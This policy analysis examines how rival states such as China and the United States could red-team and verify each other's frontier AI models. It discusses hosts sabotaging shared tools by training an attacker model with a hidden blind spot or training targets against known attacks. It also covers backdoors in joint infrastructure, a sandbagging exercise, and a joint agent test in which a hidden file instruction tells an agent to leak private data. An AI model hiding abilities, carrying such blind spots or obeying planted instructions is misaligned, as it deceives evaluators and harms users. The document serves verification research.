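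Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a hidden training run, which many people would know about, than a hidden loyalty that a handful of engineers trained into a model. If everyone who knows of a violation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, a secret shared by 1,000 people comes out 63 percent of the time and one shared by 50 people about 5 percent of the time. Rewards could help. Wasil and colleagues note that the American securities regulator paid three informants $83 million after they exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. But an American engineer who told Beijing about a secret model would probably be committing a serious crime, so the two governments would first have to create a lawful channel for such reports.

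The chip-based layers replace one asymmetry with another, because American companies design most of the leading chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of using features built into chips. Chinese inspectors would have to be confident that a rival's chip had no hidden back door. China probably lags further behind in chips than in AI models. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimates that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. Network taps and sensors should be easier to vet because they are simpler.

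These methods also aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they survey still need years of research, although one kind of tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip could take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues think states could cheat the chip-based layers until that research makes substantial progress, whereas the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. An agreement signed next year would have to rely on inspectors, informants, intelligence and red teams.

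A more basic limit is that these checks mostly show whether the delegates have the right model, so someone still has to find out whether it is dangerous. Combining checks gives more assurance only when they can detect the same violation. If the prior probability that a model has a hidden dangerous ability is 50 percent, a null result from a red team with a 30 percent chance of finding it lowers that probability to 41 percent. If the company's staff know about the ability, and interviews independently have a 60 percent chance of revealing it, two null results lower the probability to 22 percent. If nobody at the company knows, the interviews add nothing.

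The two states can partly avoid this by choosing rules that the weaker one can check. Checking a cap on the computing power used in training takes only chip counts and reruns. A rule could also require developers to run agreed tests before release, with inspectors confirming that they ran them on the real model. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas within chips that run only code both sides have approved, so that neither sees the other's secrets. They doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state. They also say that even if the security problems were solved, the science of evaluation is too young to settle many important questions, a limit that applies to the leading state's testers as well.

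### When the leading state wants to be believed

The host has a lot of control over how strong the visiting team is, because it decides how much access the team gets. A host with a sound model benefits from helping, since a null result from a stronger team is stronger evidence, while a host with something to hide would prefer a weaker team.

An offer of help is therefore evidence before anyone runs a test. If 80 percent of honest hosts and 20 percent of dishonest ones would offer help, an offer lowers a 50 percent suspicion that the host is dishonest to 20 percent. The delegates may learn much less from a refusal, because an honest company might refuse out of concern about distillation. If only 20 percent of honest hosts and 5 percent of dishonest ones offered help, a refusal would raise the suspicion from 50 percent to just 54 percent.

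Washington may have little incentive to make its claims verifiable through mutual testing, because it can already get much of what China would offer in return by downloading Chinese models. But American testers can't see unreleased Chinese models, and Chinese companies could publish less, as some already do by keeping certain models closed. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to engage even if it doesn't care about reassuring Beijing.

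But Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes that might show a rival enough to reassure it, but would hesitate to allow anything that could help it catch up, such as retraining the model on machines that the host doesn't control. Retraining best exposed hidden ability in the British sandbagging exercise, so a refusal would greatly weaken the delegates' tests. The lagging state will get the help it needs only if the leading state wants an agreement badly enough to risk helping its rival catch up.

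### If AI speeds up AI research

All three replies depend on the gap staying roughly where it is. If AI systems start to do much of the work of AI research, the state with the best systems would benefit first. With a seven-month lag and time horizons that double every four months, the leader's horizon is about 3.4 times as long as the follower's. If the leader's research then ran at double speed for a year while the follower's did not, the lag would grow to 19 months of progress at the old pace, and the leader's horizon would be about 27 times as long. When the target could handle twelve-hour tasks, the follower's own model could handle only tasks of less than half an hour. Even if both sides doubled their speed, a seven-month lag would represent twice as much progress as before, and the leader's horizon would be about 11 times as long.

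The gap may not widen this way, because the follower can learn from what the leader releases, and a shortage of chips could hold research back before it reaches double speed. If the gap does widen, the reply that it is only months would be weakened most, and the follower would have to wait 19 months, not seven, before its own model matched a sealed copy.

Chip counts would remain more reliable, though not fully reliable. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties for verification. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability tenfold, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000. That could be too few for the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, which covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Automated AI research would also run on chips, so a large effort would still use a lot of power. But inspectors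 would have more trouble telling it apart from ordinary use by customers, because monitoring every running copy of a model is hard, according to Scher and Thiergart.

A leader that is far ahead may also see less need for an agreement, and a follower that can't check anything may assume the worst. The two sides would probably find it easier to agree on terms of access while the follower is only months behind.

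### Pairs that are further apart

Russia's and Iran's own models are probably years behind the American ones. At the same doubling time, a two-year lag is a factor of 64 and a three-year lag is a factor of 512. Either country could close most of that gap by downloading a Chinese model, if it trusted the publisher, but it would still be short of testers who know the newest models, chips for long automated searches and engineers who can vet monitoring hardware.

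Such a state also has little to offer in return for inspections. A promise not to train a frontier model is worth something only from a state that could train one, so the United States would have little reason to admit Iranian inspectors. Iran would have to rely on what China or an international body found. The argument from asymmetry is close to right for a pair like this. It hardly applies to Britain, which is also far behind in building models but can use American ones and has the cooperation of the companies that make them.

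China is an unusual case because it is a rival with little trust in the leading state but is close enough technologically to test that state's models with some success. It also has frontier models of its own that it could limit in return.

### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has announced any agreement to let the other test its models. They have agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other about incidents.

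The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not survive the change of American administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the dialogue being run by generalist diplomats and White House staff rather than by institutions that could evaluate models. Also in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

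Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive. After a Washington summit later that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs. They also set up a regular dialogue. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Neither step requires access to the other side's models.

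Bessent came closer to the subject of red-teaming on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Each side could do this by describing how it tests its own models. Chinese testers might learn something about elicitation, but they would not get to attack an American model.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Red-teaming could not monitor compliance, because whether a commander makes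 the final decision is not a property of the model. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls also remained open.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December. Three days before the scheduled round, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, so they had evidently not settled even those requirements. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

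Expectations are low. McGuire suggested that September's results may be close to the most the relationship can support, and Chan called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Even an agreement on avoiding military accidents has moved slowly because views differ within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

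Both governments would also have to decide who does the testing. Asia Society finds that neither has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. CAISI has the expertise on the American side, but its published assessments of Chinese models make it an awkward partner for Beijing. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to begin technical exchanges, since neither government wants third parties to get such weapons. On the American side, the nuclear weapons agency and the national laboratories have already been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

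## Could shared tools or pooled teams close the gap?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution ready to test the other's models on its own, so they might share some of the work. The leading state could give the lagging one better tools, or several states could pool their testers in one team. Nuclear arms control offers precedents for both, and a network of AI institutes from friendly states has run three joint tests since 2024. But when the states are rivals, the one being tested has a motive to undermine any tool it knows about or supplies.

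### What the two sides could share

Test software is the easiest thing to share. Inspect, the British institute's framework, works with almost any model. A tester supplies a set of tasks, code that gives the model each task or lets it act as an agent, and code that scores the outcome. Inspect runs the test and logs every message and tool call. Inspect's code is public, so each side can read it and run its own copy, as Shanghai AI Laboratory already does. If both sides use it, either can rescore the other's logs.

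Common attack sets are nearly as easy. HarmBench's 400 requests or StrongReject's 31 jailbreak methods let two teams compare results on identical inputs.

The leading state could also lend an attacker model or computing time on its own machines. Computing time would help a country with few chips a lot, but China only a little. Delegates who ran their own attacker model on the host's machines could rerun a random sample of its work at home to check whether the host had altered the outputs. They would have to allow for small differences, because different chips can give slightly different answers to the same prompt. They couldn't check the target model this way, because they wouldn't have its parameters.

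### A tool the host knows and a tool the host made

Suppose the two states agree on a shared list of 1,000 attacks, and the company gets the list six months before the visit. Its engineers find that 100 of the attacks work and retrain the model until none does. The delegates then run the list and find no failures. They can't tell from this result whether the retraining fixed the underlying weaknesses, which would be an improvement, or only taught the model to recognise those 1,000 attacks, which would leave it vulnerable to slightly different ones.

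They would therefore prefer attacks the host has never seen, but they would have to develop those attacks with the lagging state's weaker AI industry, which is the problem sharing was supposed to solve.

So the delegates might ask for the leader's best attacker model instead. The host made this model and knows it best, and could now leave the target alone and change the attacker, training it to work normally on everything except the one flaw the host wants to hide. Even with all the attacker's parameters, the delegates might not notice, because nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to rule out a trained-in blind spot.

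The delegates can check any jailbreak the tool finds, as they can with a rented attacker, so the dilemma affects only null results. But null results are what the lagging state needs help with.

### How nuclear inspectors handled the same problem

Checking that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead involves a similar conflict. Inspectors want to measure the object in the container to confirm it's a real warhead. A detailed measurement would reveal how the warhead works, so the host won't allow it. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a detector that takes the full measurement but displays only a yes or a no. Both sides then have to trust the same instrument. The host needs to know it doesn't leak secrets, and the inspectors need to know the host hasn't rigged it to display a yes.

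Britain and Norway began working together on verifying warhead dismantlement in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it to get them, so the Norwegians could not learn anything about warhead design. In 2009 the two countries practised a dismantlement inspection in Norway, with Norwegians playing the nuclear state, British officials playing the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source standing in for the warhead. The two countries also designed an information barrier, using simple electronics that both sides could examine. It showed a green or a red light depending on whether the container held weapons-grade plutonium.

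Norway could contribute as an equal because checking the instrument took knowledge of detectors and electronics, which it had. The same should hold for any AI check of a simple property, such as whether the model has the agreed hash or how many tokens it used. It holds much less for red-teaming. Plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not someone is looking for it, so a detector that works on a known sample will work on the next one. An attacker model searches for flaws nobody has described yet, in a target that its developer can change. Norway was also Britain's ally, so the exercises could only simulate distrust between the two states.

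Inspectors can also ask for several identical copies of an instrument, use one chosen at random and take another home to dismantle. If the host rigged five of ten copies, which gives it the best odds, there would be only a 28 percent chance that the inspectors used a rigged copy and dismantled a good one. This method doesn't work for a lent attacker model, because all its copies are the same and inspectors learn very little from taking one apart.

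Rivals have found other ways to deal with an instrument that one side controls. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolutions, or it could supply the aircraft itself (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which let the two governments compare their different preferred methods on the same explosions. In an AI version, testers from both states would attack the same frozen model separately, each team with its own tools.

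### Partial fixes for a shared tool

Timing protects the test better than secrecy does. If the host commits to a hash of the model and its filters before the delegates reveal any attacks, it can't train that model against them. But it can still read every prompt that reaches its machines, so the delegates should assume that the next model will be trained on all of them.

Private test items therefore lose their value with use. A delegation could write 5,000 and draw 500 at random for each visit, enough for ten visits. If the two sides make the draw together, the host can't accuse the delegates of picking the hardest items. At ten items per person per day, writing 5,000 would take one specialist about 500 working days, or a team of ten about ten weeks. Private items mainly protect against memorising. If the delegates use a well-known jailbreak technique with a new request, a target trained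 against the technique will still refuse. That's a fair result, since it would also refuse a criminal who used the same technique.

Comparing the success rates of shared and private attacks can reveal whether the host has trained its model against the shared ones. If 3 of 300 shared attacks succeed and 30 of 300 private ones do, the difference is too large to be luck. The private attacks might be better, so the delegates should also run both sets on an older model that the company finished before it saw the shared list. If both sets succeed equally often on that model, training against the shared list likely explains the difference on the newer one.

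The delegates can check a lent attacker by running it on flaws they have planted. Suppose it normally finds a planted flaw 80 percent of the time, but the host has trained it to miss one kind completely. If the delegates plant one flaw of each of 50 kinds, they should expect about ten misses even without sabotage, so the sabotage won't stand out. If they plant five of each kind, an attacker that hasn't been sabotaged would miss all five of a given kind only about once in 3,000 times, so a complete miss would be very suspicious. This takes 250 trials and a list of kinds that includes the one the host wants to hide. The host could also train the attacker to fail only against models from the host's own company. The delegates would then have to plant the flaws in copies of the target, which again requires the host's permission.

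The two sides could also build the tool together, starting from an open-weight model and using training data that both have read. This is awkward for the attacker, because the host would learn exactly how the tool works and could train the target model against it during development. Either side could also sabotage the tool. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could place a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure.

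A judge model is better suited to being built jointly than an attacker model. The host learns from the judge what both sides count as a dangerous answer, which the host should know anyway. Each side can check the judge against answers its own experts have graded, and the two can keep correcting it until they agree. So the lagging state probably has more to gain from proposing a shared judge than from asking to borrow an attacker.

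### What the institutes' joint tests found

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is the closest existing equivalent to a pooled team. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

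The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, using both Inspect and Moonshot, a framework from Singapore. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore at first measured 89.9 percent on a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. The teams then read each other's code and logs and found that they had extracted the answers differently and set different length limits. After the correction, Singapore measured 96.2 percent, which means its first run had counted more than two and a half times as many wrong answers.

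On a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote their own prompts to see how much difference it made. Britain and Singapore used basic instructions and scored 73.3 and 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving its prompts, and scored 82.7. Three competent, friendly teams were up to nine points apart on the same public model. If a Chinese and an American team got results like these on a safety test, each government could suspect the other of cheating, even if the cause was only a length limit. Friendly teams can find the cause by exchanging code and logs, but rivals who did that would reveal their private tests.

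A second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the exercise's leaders and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the same nine participants tested AI agents in the third and largest exercise. Neither the United States nor China took part. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each of nine languages had 156 tasks, such as one in which a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to send someone's private data to a stranger. Two unnamed models acted as the agents, two others judged their behaviour, and people then graded the same behaviour.

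The larger agent, a closed model, behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average, and the smaller open-weight one in about 23 percent. Each model had only one run per language. One judge, a large closed model, disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other, a smaller open-weight model, on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. In one case, the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

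The people also disagreed with each other. They had to discuss, for instance, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Institutes from two rival states would have more to disagree about, and they would need to agree on answers before anyone could train a shared judge.

Britain, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open-weight models. They used the same set of 40 hacking puzzles as the Shanghai laboratory, in a version written by CAISI, though the Americans took no part in the tests. The teams' most useful findings were about errors in their own tests. A keyword search found signs of environment problems, such as missing files or services that didn't respond, in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which alone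 caused four of ten attempts to fail. A host that supplied the test environment could plant faults like these and call them bugs. Delegates would have to read the logs of failed attempts, or they would record weak results that the test environment had caused.

Repeated runs also mattered. On about half of the tasks in the easier of the two hacking sets, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a team that tried each task once would have missed much of what the models could do.

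Pooling clearly added language skills. The Canadian institute, which graded the Farsi tests, found that agents often began a harmful task in Farsi but didn't finish it because they couldn't operate the translated tools. It concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi rather than safer, and it expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. A team without Farsi speakers might have taken the unfinished tasks as a sign of safety. Chinese testers could provide similar help with Mandarin.

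The exercises don't show that pooled teams find more flaws than one strong institute. The participants wanted to improve their methods and said results were not their main focus. They tested public or unnamed models, either had the companies' cooperation or didn't need it, and worked with nobody trying to deceive them.

### Whether China takes part

China isn't a member and didn't take part in any of the three exercises. In early 2025, DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* described its involvement in the institutes' meetings and joint tests as uncertain. China's counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched that February. Singer and colleagues read it as a sign that China will discuss these risks outside the United Nations, though it usually prefers to work through the UN. The association's members that test models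 include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

Contact happens at workshops. The association held a closed meeting on evaluation and standards in Shanghai in July 2026, with more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) mentions no agreement on joint testing. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who leads much of Tsinghua University's AI work, told the meeting that trust would come from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce.

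Chinese testers can read the network's general advice, since it published its first best-practice document that same month, but they are unlikely to get the sensitive parts. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed evaluations should be repeatable in principle but had not settled what evaluators should share. A later Canadian government paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. AISI's summary of the Canadian position gives jailbreak methods and test questions on weapons and hacking as examples.

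Members also have reasons to withhold information from each other. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. If close allies limit what they tell each other about breaking models, a rival can't expect to learn much about it by joining the network.

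### Giving everyone the same data

The nuclear test ban uses a different kind of pooling, in which states share the evidence but each judges it alone. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, about 300 sensor stations around the world pick up the shock waves and radioactive particles from nuclear explosions. The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which passes them on to every member state along with its own analysis. Each government, not the centre, decides whether an explosion was a nuclear test. States with few experts get free software and training.

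The system works well. Baker found no known major failures, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It operates even though the treaty has never entered into force, which suggests that states can build a technical system before they agree on the rules it serves. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

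An AI version would record every prompt, answer and token count in a joint test and send the record to all participants at the same time. A small device between the delegates' machines and the target could sign each entry so that nobody could alter it later. A lagging state could then see whether the host had cut the token budget. It could regrade the answers whenever it had a better judge, or ask another government to do so. Regrading could help a lot, because the judges in the network's exercise often disagreed with people.

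Red-teaming differs from test-ban monitoring in two ways, though. Test-ban stations can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away without the responsible state's consent, but red-teamers can record a session only if the host allows it. Also, while a seismic reading doesn't teach anyone to build a bomb, the transcript of a successful biology jailbreak might teach someone to make a pathogen, so sending it to every member would spread the danger that the test was meant to find.

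Participants would therefore have to divide the record by sensitivity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, has outlined such a scheme for biology in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Some details go to the public, some only to trusted experts, and some stay private. Between rivals, the group of details shared only with experts would be small. It might include the number of successes, the type of request and a hash of each transcript, which would let a government later prove which transcript it had seen without publishing it.

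### Who should be on the team

A coalition of lagging states would be the most independent option and, in principle, more likely to find flaws than a single state. If three teams work independently and each has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 66 percent. If the prior probability of a flaw is 50 percent, it would fall to 26 percent after all three teams found nothing, compared with 41 percent after one team found nothing.

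But the teams would probably use similar tools, since the best attackers they could trust are the same few open-weight models. Suppose those tools can't find 60 percent of flaws and find the other 40 percent three times out of four. Each team would have 30 percent power, but three teams together would have only 39 percent. Three null results would leave the probability at 38 percent, only three points lower than one team's null result would. A coalition therefore gains most from members who bring a different attacker, language or kind of specialist.

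For China, a coalition with weaker AI states would add people and diplomatic weight but hardly any AI ability. Those states would gain more, because they could use China's models and chips. American allies could form another coalition, with better tools. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, some policy experts want a group of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to shape rules for AI because they doubt that Washington is acting in good faith. Their proposal is about rules rather than testing. Most of these countries depend on American companies for access to models, and might lose it if their coalition included China.

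A mixed team of delegates and experts from the leading state would supply the experience with the newest closed models that the lagging state finds hardest to get. American experts know how the filters work and which kinds of attack have nearly succeeded. But they also have a reason to steer the team away from the worst flaws, and they would see all the delegates' ideas. The delegates could limit the damage by letting the host's experts suggest attacks but not veto any, and by grading the model's answers themselves.

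When two teams attack the same model separately, the overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the host's team finds ten flaws, the visitors find six, and four are on both lists. The visitors found four of the host's ten, or 40 percent. If that rate holds for all the flaws, there are about 15 in total, and the teams have found 12 of them. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be as high as 19. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

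The method also makes some forms of cheating pointless. If the host left out a random half of its findings, it would report five flaws, two of them also on the visitors' list, and the estimated total would still be 15. If it left out only the hardest ones to find, the estimate could drop to six. Each team should therefore seal its list before seeing the other's, so that the host at least has to guess which flaws the visitors missed. Flaws that are easy for both teams to find also lower the estimate, and testers would have to agree on when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw.

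The third option is to hire private testers. Several organisations in the United States and Britain test leading models professionally, and their staff have recent practice and can use the best American models as tools. Hiring them would give the lagging state skills it can't quickly build at home. But most of these testers depend on American developers for early access, and some for income, so they might hesitate to embarrass a developer at Beijing's request. American law or the developers' contracts might also forbid the work, and Beijing would wonder whom the testers answered to.

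That worry would be smaller if each government paid half and received the full results. Each could also reject particular testers, as states can reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The delegates could plant flaws in some of the models they give the hired team, without telling it which ones. If the team reported the flaws, Beijing would have some evidence of its skill, but less of its loyalty.

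### Does cooperation arm a rival?

The main objection in the leading state is that all of this teaches a competitor how to get more out of AI. Elicitation skills are useful to inspectors, but also to anyone who wants a model to find software flaws or help with a weapon. A delegate who learns to draw out an American model's full hacking ability can use the same techniques on a Chinese one. If the visitors find a working jailbreak in a model already on sale, they can take it home and use it.

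Bucknall and colleagues sort the risks into four kinds. Joint safety research can advance AI abilities for everyone; their example is training models on human feedback, which made them safer but also more useful. It can help the follower more than the leader. It can expose secrets in other fields, especially when the tests concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. And it can let either side do harm directly, for example through a backdoor.

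The objection has some historical support. Bucknall and colleagues describe how joint ventures with American firms significantly boosted China's technology industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI. But Microsoft published the design, and the whole field used it, including American companies.

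Much of the software and many of the practice models are already public, so the leader loses nothing by sharing them. The objection to sharing is strongest for what isn't public, such as recent experience in getting the most out of closed models, which is also what the delegates most need.

One compromise would borrow the idea of the information barrier. The host's staff could run their best elicitation tools on tasks that the delegates choose, and the delegates would see the scores but not the methods. They would have to trust that the host had really tried, but they could test this with planted flaws or by checking that the host's scores beat those from their own weaker tools.

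The leader has sometimes decided that giving a rival a safety technology was in its own interest. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides wanted to prevent accidents and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A judge model or a logging device would meet the same standard, but a top-quality attacker model would not.

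Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may suit cooperation between rivals better than other kinds of safety research. Former American officials are more doubtful about talks in general. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven of them and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for American and Chinese negotiators. The officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The risk that AI helps someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons ranked near the top when importance was counted as well as feasibility. The poll had only 13 respondents, all found through Kimmel's contacts and referrals.

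The two governments' interests therefore align most closely on a topic where test details are most sensitive. This may be less of a problem for the United States and China than it seems, because a test of whether a model would help a novice contains little that either state's experts don't already know. Iran or another state without nuclear weapons could learn much more from taking part.

Critics of any talks, Kimmel also notes, argue that Beijing has an incentive to give up very little while long negotiations delay any change, and that the two governments mean different things by words such as "safety" and "controllable". Kimmel accepts these points but thinks cooperation is still worthwhile on a range of shared risks. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, likewise argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should continue alongside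 competition.

A state could lose access to a lent attacker, a mixed team or time on the host's machines when relations break down, perhaps when it most wanted to check a model. China suspended several dialogues with the United States after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military didn't connect the American defence secretary's call on a crisis line. Software and models that a state had already downloaded would still work.

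### Which remedy supplies which missing input

The most serious shortage is an attacker as strong as the target that the delegates can trust when it finds nothing, and no remedy supplies it fully. The other missing inputs are easier to match:

| Missing input | Remedy that helps most | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A strong attacker outside the host's control | A lent attacker tried on planted flaws, or hired testers who use leading models | Blind spots that nobody thought to plant |
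| Reliable grading of expert-level answers | A jointly built judge, and shared logs that each side can regrade | Answers that need laboratory work to check |
| Control over the target's token budget | Signed logs that record the tokens used | The host still has to agree to a large budget |
| Experience with the newest closed models | Mixed teams, or hired private testers | Independence, and the leader's fear of teaching a rival |
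| Grading nuclear answers without revealing secrets | Novice-level questions, with an agreed yes-or-no result | Questions that only a weapons expert could ask |
| Volunteers who may use the target | A study in a third country that both sides accept | The developer's consent |
| Private tasks and realistic simulations | Items written by a coalition and drawn at random | Each item wears out after one use |
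| A practised standing team | Joint exercises like the institutes' | Authority over companies at home |
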